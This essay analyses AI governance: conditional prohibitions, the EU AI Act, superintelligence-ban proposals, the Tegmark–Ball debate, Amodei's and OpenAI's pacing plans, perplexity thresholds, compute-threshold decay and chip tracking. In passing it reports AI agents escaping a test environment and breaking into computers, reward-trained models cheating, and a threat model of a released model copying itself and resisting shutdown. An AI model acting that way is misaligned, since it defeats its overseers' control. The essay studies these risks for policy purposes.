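A government can forbid a system until someone meets announced conditions, such as proof of safety. This is a *conditional prohibition*, and it is an alternative to both a ban that ignores evidence and a scheme that approves whatever passes its tests. Most countries treat new medicines this way, and the charters that Sanders and Casar want for advanced AI would work similarly.

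### Three settings

A conditional prohibition can be almost as strict as a permanent ban or almost as loose as no rule at all. That depends on how lawmakers answer three questions:

1. Who has to prove what? The developer may have to show that a system is safe, or the government may have to show that it is dangerous.
2. How high is the standard?
3. What happens if the evidence is inconclusive?

Under a 1938 American law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless officials objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the official who reviewed the application, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she kept telling the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She was still doing so when doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe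 birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug stayed illegal until officials approved it.

The choice of how to treat systems of uncertain safety can matter more than the tests do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator tests 100 AI systems and finds that 25 are safe and 15 are dangerous, but cannot tell about the other 60. Companies can sell 25 systems if the doubtful ones stay illegal, and 85 if the doubtful ones are legal until someone proves them dangerous.

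A standard that nobody can meet turns a conditional prohibition into an ordinary ban. Suppose the company with the medical triage assistant had to show, at the 95% confidence level, that the assistant misses fewer than one emergency in a million. The company would need about three million emergencies in a row without a miss, and its clinics might never see that many. Another law might only require a form stating that the company has considered the risks. Every company would meet that standard, so the law would in effect permit every system. Two politicians who both promise "no dangerous AI until it is proven safe" can therefore want nearly opposite policies.

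Unlike a plain ban, a conditional prohibition gives companies a reason to work towards the safety standard, even if nobody can meet it yet. After governments restricted CFCs, manufacturers developed replacements, and AI developers might likewise spend more on safety research if it were the only way to sell a stronger model. But if they thought the standard was impossible to meet, they would probably spend the money on lobbying to lower it.

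### What the EU's AI Act forbids and requires

The European Union's AI Act contains both outright and conditional bans. The outright bans apply even if a system is shown to be safe. They include bans on some kinds of social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and most attempts to read people's emotions at work or school.

For uses that the Act classes as *high-risk*, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, a company has to control the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and assess its system against the Act's requirements before selling it. The triage assistant would almost certainly be high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. These rules are a conditional prohibition, though often a mild one, because the company does the assessment itself for most of the listed uses.

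The Act treats the most powerful general-purpose models differently, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Developers have to test such models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to train or release them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays on sale unless the European Commission finds grounds to restrict it.

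The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models in August 2026. The timing of the high-risk duties is less settled. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. One of its main reasons was that the detailed technical standards were not ready. This made the duties hard to apply, because officials had not yet decided what would count as the proof they require.

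### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published a statement supporting a much stricter conditional prohibition. The statement, which Shapira reads out in the podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supported building it.

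Anyone who wants to build superintelligence would have to satisfy both conditions, and the ban would last as long as there was doubt. The standard is vague, as one would expect of a statement written for many people to sign. If every AI researcher put the risk of human extinction at 5%, they would agree on the risk, but it is unclear whether that would count as a consensus that superintelligence was safe. A law would have to specify which scientists count, what share of them must agree, and what level of risk they must agree on.

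The condition about public support is separate from the evidence on safety. People might accept that a superintelligence was perfectly safe and still not want one, perhaps because they wanted to keep their jobs. The statement would let them refuse it, but an ordinary assurance scheme would not. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree. If Americans were strongly in favour and Indians strongly against, a worldwide ban would need some rule for combining their answers.

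Both conditions apply to superintelligence in general. A drug regulator can approve one company's drug and refuse another's, but under the statement the ban would presumably end for every developer at once, including those much less careful than the ones who had persuaded the scientists. A government would therefore need some kind of licensing once the ban ended.

### Tegmark and Ball on licensing AI like drugs and aircraft

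Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, defended the statement in the debate. He argued that without such a rule, companies are free to build superintelligence even if nobody knows how to control it. He complained that the United States had more rules for sandwiches than for superintelligence, and argued that no other industry has such freedom. A company that wants to sell a drug or an aircraft must first satisfy independent experts.

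His opponent was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball argued that a law would have to define superintelligence and would end up banning things that people want. He imagined a system that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any person, and speeds up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers that worried Tegmark.

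AI has moved towards that description faster than Ball expected. It already speeds up AI research, and Amodei writes that it is surpassing people "in domain after domain". This progress makes Ball's warning about definitions more pressing, as the dispute over the precursor traits in the Sanders–Casar bill shows. But it doesn't support his claim that such systems would be safe, since some of them have broken into companies' computers.

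Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Drug regulators have no special rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without arms. They make the company measure all the side effects, and independent experts then weigh the harms against the benefits. The law could similarly make an AI company show that its system will not teach terrorists to make biological weapons and that people can keep it under control. Tegmark's example was thalidomide, and he greatly overstated the harm it did in the United States. Kelsey had kept it off the market there, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

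Ball said that this was a licensing regime, not a ban on superintelligence. He had a point, but a licensing regime can have the same effect as a ban if no developer can meet the standard.

His best argument was about what a developer would have to prove. Aviation regulators ask for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as what metal the turbine blades contain, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark replied that builders of nuclear reactors have to calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. But engineers can do that calculation because a reactor has parts with known failure rates. If the main cooling system fails once in 100 years, and the backup independently fails one time in 100 when it is needed, both fail about once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet break down a model's chance of escaping human control into parts that can be measured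 this way.

Nobody might be able to meet Tegmark's standard for the most capable systems. He would accept that. If a company can't make a convincing case that its system is safe, he wants the regulator to reject the system and tell the company to come back when it can. Ball thinks the world would then lose "a lot of wonderful possibilities". They disagree largely about how dangerous the systems are, because wrongly rejecting a safe system does the same harm on either view, while wrongly approving a dangerous one does far more harm if Tegmark is right.

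Ball also worried that, because AI can do so many kinds of work, a regulator with power over all of it would face political pressure from everyone whose job or business AI threatened. They might demand, for instance, that a developer prove its model would not cause job losses. This is a good reason for a legislature to write a short list of harms into the law, though Ball doubted that democratic politics would keep it short.

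Ball preferred to rely mainly on lawsuits against companies that behave recklessly. When Tegmark asked whom the companies would pay if everyone was extinct, Ball conceded that liability does not help in that case. He also accepted that a pandemic could cause far more damage than OpenAI could pay for, and that such risks are a classic case for other kinds of policy.

Ball suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government. Even if he is right, a company can lose control of a model before releasing it, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped from a test environment. A rule that applies only to release would not have prevented that escape.

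### Amodei's plan

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI both published proposals on 30 November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds Google DeepMind to the companies that asked for strict limits that day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei again rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise about safety, he writes, it would stop. He proposes a law with five parts, whose details Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out:

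1. Developers assess the risks of every frontier model from the time they start training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for serious dangers, as in his earlier scheme. The government can block training runs as well as releases.
3. The outside evaluators that he called for in September become compulsory and work much as bank examiners do.
4. Companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.
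5. A qualified agency blocks models that cross set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

This goes beyond ordinary product testing because the government could block training. Parekh, who worked at Goldman Sachs for two decades, calls it close to a licence to train. The government could stop a training run because a model was too capable for its safeguards, even if nobody could identify an imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

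Amodei suggests that the wait should last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A wait by itself is a short pause rather than a conditional prohibition, because it can end without anybody showing that the model is safe. It is useful if evaluators find problems in that time and the government then acts on them. It could still slow capability research noticeably. If Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, released ten weeks apart, had both counted as frontier advances, a 90-day wait would have kept 5.1 out of capability research until after 5.2 was on sale.

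Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version voluntarily. Parekh reports that the company is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is close but not where the edge is. He argues that slowing from 90 km/h to 85 will not save the driver, who needs to "stop the car".

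Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add about 12 to 18 months. That is much closer to the delay of a year or two that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

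The fog comparison is apt if nobody can tell how dangerous the next model is. If evaluators can tell, it is sensible to proceed slowly enough to spot the danger in time. Supporters of a ban mostly doubt that today's tests are good enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on several points of law but calls the best safety standards that Anthropic offers "woefully inadequate". He also objects that when Anthropic races in order to set an example of safety, it encourages others to race.

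David Sacks, a White House adviser, attacks the plan from the opposite side as *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. The charge has some basis. If audits and resident evaluators cost a company $50 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported in October, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million. Yet a start-up of that size could hardly afford to train a frontier model, so the rules would rarely apply to it.

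Amodei also asks for things that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. He wants states to stay free to pass safety laws stricter than the federal one, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Sacks's charge would be more convincing if Amodei had asked for one weak national rule that replaced all the others.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a related worry about the September essay, asking whether the industry should police itself when Anthropic was winning the race. The November plan partly addresses this worry by giving the decisions to government. Congress would have to pass the plan first, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that even a Democratic Congress might get an unfavourable response from the White House.

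### OpenAI's plan and the perplexity measure

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, treats human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

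This proposal has the form of a conditional prohibition but no legal force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is harsh, since OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September even though this hurt its competitive position. But because the proposal sets no specific limit and names no enforcer, it restrains only companies that choose to follow it.

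The settings of the main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What someone has to show | Who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe, and the public wants it | Not stated | The ban continues |
| Amodei | Safeguards match the model's capability | A government agency | Depends on whether the law requires permission or lets the agency object |
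| OpenAI | Safeguards are sufficient for the next level of capability | Not stated | Developers should stay below the limit, but nothing compels them |

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token). If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

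perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a passage has four words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the *loss*.

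Better methods can keep a model under a compute threshold, but its perplexity will still show how well it predicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluator METR who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason. Developers also track the loss while they train a model, so they could stop a run when it reached a perplexity limit.

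Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss measures a model after *pretraining*, when it has learned to predict text, and misses what it gains from the *reinforcement learning* that follows. In that second stage, developers reward the model for good answers, which teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

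Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop pretraining and use its remaining chips for reinforcement learning, which would make its model more capable without changing its official score. This could even make matters worse, since models trained with rewards sometimes learn to cheat to get them.

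This is a convincing criticism of a limit based only on loss. But OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on this than their disagreement suggests. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, suggested combining it with other measurements, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures.

Perplexity is also a poor match for OpenAI's stated aim of limiting AI relative to people. Even fairly weak language models beat people at guessing the next word, although people were much better than those models at running a business or planning a crime. A company would still need other tests to find out how a model with a given perplexity compares with people at anything that matters. OpenAI seems to recognise part of this problem, because it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

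### Approving the next step

Ball also objected to a ban because researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating. Somebody has to build at least large parts of one under tight control, he argued, and if the law lets only one approved group do this, that group has a monopoly, perhaps under a cartel of governments.

Carlsmith is much more sympathetic to restraint but has a similar concern. Extra time is useful mainly because researchers can spend it learning to make AI safe, and a regime that halts all AI work may stop them from doing so. He therefore thinks a good regime should probably let safety research continue and be able to approve safe steps (he calls this "greenlighting") as well as forbid dangerous ones.

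Such rules are difficult but familiar within one country. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certified that it had met clear safety standards. No international body has comparable authority over states. A world government might, but he doubts that creating one would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the danger from AI, because it would concentrate so much power. He worries that international restraint tends to centralise AI development even without a world government, and more so if the regime has to run safety research and approve new systems.

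Existing treaties offer limited guidance. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention check that states have destroyed their stocks, but they never decide whether to allow a country a slightly stronger nerve gas. An AI treaty with approvals would require roughly that kind of decision, because each approved system could be more useful to an army than the last.

Suppose the United States and China each have an agency that examines new systems. Each agency approves 10% of dangerous systems and refuses 30% of safe ones (these figures are invented), and their mistakes are independent.

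| Rule | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both agencies must approve | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| Either agency can approve | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% |

For a system that could kill everyone, requiring both approvals looks clearly better. But the figures hold only if the agencies' mistakes are honest. If an American company applied first, the Chinese agency would have a reason to reject even a system it believed was safe, because approval would put the United States ahead. The American agency could do the same to a Chinese company, and the share of safe systems approved would fall well below 49%.

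The agencies would also need evidence. To judge an American model properly, Chinese experts would want to see how its developers trained it and what happened in its tests. That information is much of what they would need to build their own model. The American government would be reluctant to share it, but could not expect China to approve a system without it.

Governments could avoid some of this by approving a level of capability for everyone at once, or by building the next system together. Approval for everyone gives neither country an automatic lead, but it also allows the least careful developer to proceed. A joint project would settle who gets the system, but it would create the concentrated power that worries both Ball and Carlsmith. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would have to solve this problem before they could agree to lift the ban.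 If they could not, the ban would last until one of them decided to stop waiting.

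## How growing use of AI changes which rules remain possible

Governments that can't agree on a ban today may not be able to enforce one later. A ban that they could enforce in 2026 might be unenforceable in 2031, when more people own AI chips, training takes less computation and more jobs depend on AI. People who argue that AI adoption is inevitable cite its spread as evidence that a ban would fail, but the spread may also be one of the causes of that failure.

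### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that governments can easily change the course of a new technology early on, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A city in 1900 could easily have kept cars out, but nobody knew what exhaust fumes would do to its air. By 1960 people knew, but many lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

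*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that an early technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only once people deploy it widely and build it into their lives. So as use grows, a government learns more about the harms, but they become harder to correct.

Collingridge called the second effect entrenchment, though *lock-in* is the more common name. It occurs when growing dependence, investment or spread makes a later change of course difficult or impossible. In one of his examples, electricity planners expected demand to grow and built extra power stations just in case. Customers used more electricity because it was plentiful, so the forecast came true. Developers who build data centres for customers they don't yet have could cause something similar, because spare capacity lowers prices, which attracts users.

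He also listed features that make a technology hard to give up, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A frontier data centre has all of them. But its size also makes it hard to hide, which makes a ban easier to police.

The dilemma is a useful warning rather than a law. It doesn't specify when "early" ends, and change that is "costly and slow" is still possible. Governments phased out CFCs after refrigeration had relied on them for decades. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, rather than relying on better forecasting.

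### Fifteen ways to lose the option of a ban

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain frontier development if they came to see it as too dangerous. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) He uses the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues as his model. He lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could make such a ban harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

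| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked chips | Cheating on chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | None |
| Weakening compute thresholds | None | Training across many small sites, failed limits on research | Better methods, new kinds of AI |
| Dangerous models already built | None | None | Building one, releasing one, releasing one that can run without people |
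| Loss of political feasibility | Company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak deterrence | Dependence and public support, shifts in world power | None |

Barnett's institute wants a halt, and in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour building an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI) and eventually using it. This gives Barnett a motive to find that time is short. The ratings are also his own judgements, and some are debatable. For example, he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that their widespread proliferation might be "effectively irreversible".

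Of the first group, smuggled chips worry him most, because they may leave no sales or bank records for investigators to follow. Governments could add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban or refusing to let rivals inspect military data centres. For now, though, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

If states stopped trusting the devices that monitor chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm they were off. A ban meant to stop only training would then shut down existing chatbots too.

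The developments also make each other worse. Better methods are more dangerous when there are many untracked chips to use them on. A war between the United States and China could prevent agreement on inspections and give both sides more reason to race.

Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty would support acting early in almost any year, so the urgency has to come from the trends he describes, such as the spread of chips to more countries and the race to automate AI research.

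### Why it is easier to restrict training than inference

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that just a few chips can run it afterwards. Suppose that training takes 100,000 chips and running the model takes eight. Inspectors would have to find only one enormous site to prevent the training, but they would have to check every group of eight chips to prevent anyone from running the model. The chips from that one site would make 12,500 such groups.

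Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. Part of the fall comes from competition between sellers, so the number of chips needed may not shrink as quickly, but inspectors' work would still get harder each year.

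Under the treaty, people could keep running existing models, because its drafters don't consider those models catastrophically dangerous. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor what people run as well as what they train, even on small groups of chips. A law firm that kept a few chips in its own office might then have to open them to inspection.

Deleting the dangerous model would not solve the problem, because even a government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

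The worst case on his list is the release of a dangerous model that can obtain computers, copy itself and adapt when people try to shut it down. He cites a report by the research organisation RAND on countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would work.

The gap between training and inference might also narrow. Running a model for longer on a problem can make it more capable without further training. If enough extra computation made a legally trained model dangerous, a limit on training alone would not prevent that. However, that much computation might require a large group of chips, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

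### How long a fixed threshold would last

How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on how fast training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today, and that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the ability slips under the limit after

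t = log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log r = 2 ÷ log r years,

using logarithms to base 10. It would fall below 10²², the level under which the treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves training unmonitored, after twice as long.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until it falls below 10²⁴ | Years until it falls below 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
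| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Governments would have about four years to revise the threshold at a rate of 3 times a year, but just over one year at 60 times, which is less time than many treaties take to ratify.

The row for 1.6 times a year uses a rate below Barnett's range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found roughly that rate when training data and model size were held fixed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, guesses about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and suspects that much of the progress comes from better data, which Gundlach's figure leaves out.

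A working ban might slow this progress. Estimates near 60 measure how fast developers match an ability someone else has already reached, sometimes by training on the stronger model's outputs. Developers could not catch up this way if the ban stopped everyone from building the stronger model.

Some improvements also help more at larger scales. Ho describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If much of the recent progress is like this, limiting the size of training runs would also limit the gains from better methods. Ho warns against relying too heavily on one study that used small models.

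Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. In the example above, the threshold lasts more than a year even at the fastest rate. A few months would be right only if the most capable legal models were already close to dangerous, or if governments were slow to notice that the requirement had fallen.

### What commercial use adds

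Barnett expects people to depend more on AI as they build it into the economy, the armed forces and daily life, which will make restraint seem a greater sacrifice. They may also grow fond of AI companions, or credit AI with medical breakthroughs. Investors fund data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. AI companies become richer and better able to lobby. Barnett mentions one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

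Barnett would let people keep existing systems partly to reduce opposition to a training ban. That would not satisfy investors in data centres, who would lose money under the ban even if every current customer kept the service. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

If commercial use of AI stopped growing tomorrow but Google kept funding research from its advertising profits, researchers would still find better methods, smugglers would still move chips, and a developer might still build a dangerous model or let someone steal it. The five developments that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse are all technical ones like these, and they could happen with little adoption. By contrast, he rates dependence as difficult to reverse and lobbying as reversible.

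The separation is incomplete, because customers' money pays for some of the research. Commercial use can also spread chips across more sites. A law firm that buys its own chips to run a chatbot adds a site for inspectors to watch, whereas one that rents its chatbot from a company with a large data centre does not. Barnett therefore suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computing instead. With such a policy, adoption could grow a good deal without making a training ban much harder to enforce.

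### How use can make restraint easier

Growing use can also create demand for restraint. Barnett acknowledges that job losses and misuse could offset public support for AI. Someone who loses her job to an AI system may vote for a ban she would never have considered before AI was widely used. In the summer of 2026, stronger models did more to build support for a slowdown than to weaken it. Axios wrote in July that momentum for a pause or another way of pacing AI had reached a "historic tipping point" after a series of impressive and unsettling advances.

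Officials showed that summer that they could still interrupt a commercial product. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that AI is already too entrenched for a government to restrict. It is only weak evidence that a government could withdraw AI permanently, because customers could wait a few weeks or use another model.

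People also learn about a technology's harms by using it, as they did with aircraft, but they mostly learn about harms from the systems they already have. Waiting for experience with chatbots could therefore use up the time to act on superintelligence without providing the evidence needed to justify action.

Backlash can lead to bad rules as well as good ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants faster innovation, warns that if serious harms appear before governments have prepared, frightened politicians may resort to crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

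### Tracking chips and keeping the option open

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted society to have "the option to buy time", as quoted by thezvi. Barnett's proposals are meant to preserve that option without using it yet. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop tools to distinguish training from inference, and make companies report their models' abilities, safety incidents and hardware stocks. He also wants the United States and China to exchange information, such as the locations of their main data centres, so they have some practice before they need an agreement. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

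The US Congress is already considering one of these tools, though for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop people from smuggling advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways of checking where a chip is: inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chip itself. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a message within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

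The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In December the House included the bill in its annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

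*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out weaknesses in a March version of the act. That version would let officials choose another method instead of inspections, and any inspections would be "periodic" rather than random, which could give a cheat time to move the chips. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about periodic inspections is sound. Barnett wants a much stricter standard, under which chips would work only if they could securely prove where they were. Even that would show where a chip was but not what it was being used for, so inspectors would still need a way to recognise forbidden training.

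IFP recommends similar preparations, including a data centre that inspectors can fully verify and talks with China on managing fast advances in AI. But it proposes a different kind of pacing, in which companies would move chips and staff from automated AI research to safety work or to serving more customers if that research passed a danger threshold. Commercial adoption would speed up while the riskiest kind of frontier development slowed.

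### Radical optionality

A government can prepare in this way without wanting a halt. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), of the research institute LawAI, think a treaty against frontier development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly acquiring the ability to regulate well.

The case for building a government agency to oversee AI before the danger is obvious has four premises. First, AI could transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Second, nobody knows what its abilities, benefits and risks will be. Third, its military importance means it will need some government oversight. Fourth, a competent agency takes years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late.

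Winter and Bullock want reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and higher pay for technical staff. They also want agencies to be able to update definitions. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its R1 system. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold fairly quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass a new law.

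Laws can close off options too. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposal because Congress rarely passes laws, so the country might have gone a decade with neither state nor federal rules. They warn that regulation tends to be hard to undo. A mistaken ban could therefore become entrenched, just as a harmful technology can.

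### What the preparations cost

Keeping the option open costs money, but not much by the industry's standards. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a day. Winter and Bullock would pay almost any sum, because they think even a 5% chance of improving such a huge transition is worth it. But that reasoning would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping, including two that worked against each other. The indirect risks are more serious. Inspectors could leak trade secrets, and foreign customers might avoid chips that report to Washington.

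Governments could also abuse these powers. Winter and Bullock say the Trump administration appeared to do so in a contract dispute with Anthropic, when it used powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish the company for its negotiating position. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. A rule that makes companies report test results is hard to abuse, but a chip that stops working unless its location is verified gives more power to whoever controls the check. Nvidia made a related objection to hidden controls in 2025, saying there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor (Taipei Times, 2025).

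Finally, a government that has the means to impose a ban may impose one by mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that AI becomes dangerous enough to justify a ban. If it does, preparing for a ban raises the chance of an effective one from 20% to 60%. If it doesn't, preparing raises the chance of a ban from 2% to 10%. Preparing therefore adds 8 percentage points (0.2 × 0.4) to the overall chance of an effective, justified ban and 6.4 points (0.8 × 0.08) to the chance of a mistaken one. On these figures, it is worthwhile if failing to ban dangerous AI is more than 0.8 times as bad as banning safe AI. Someone who fears extinction will easily accept that, but someone who thinks the main danger is losing decades of medical progress may not.

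Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that reporting and testing don't themselves give officials the power to ban anything. This reply defends their plan better than it defends Barnett's, which is designed to make a halt possible. But the 10% figure could also be too high for either plan, because officials who have studied AI for years may be less likely to ban something harmless than officials who start learning about it just after an accident.

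## How the forecast should affect the choice between assurance and a ban

Step 4 of the argument is that governments should not attempt a ban that cannot hold, and step 5 is the conclusion that they should choose assurance. Even if the forecast behind these steps is mostly right and a ban on frontier development would probably fail, it might still be worth attempting. Doctors sometimes recommend a treatment that works for one patient in four, if the disease is bad enough and the side effects are mild.

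### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A government either relies on assurance or tries for a ban, and each outcome has a loss:

- A is the expected loss if the government relies on assurance.
- B is the loss from AI if a ban holds. It is more than zero because someone may build a dangerous system after the ban ends.
- D is the cost of the benefits that the ban delays.
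- F is the loss if the government tries for a ban and fails.
- p is the chance that the ban holds.

For frontier AI, we can let one unit of loss be as bad as a 1 percentage point chance of human extinction. The expected loss from trying for a ban is p(B + D) + (1 − p)F. If F is greater than B + D, this is less than A when

p > (F − A)/(F − B − D).

Let A = 10, B = 2 and D = 1. A ban that holds then costs 3, which is 7 less than assurance.

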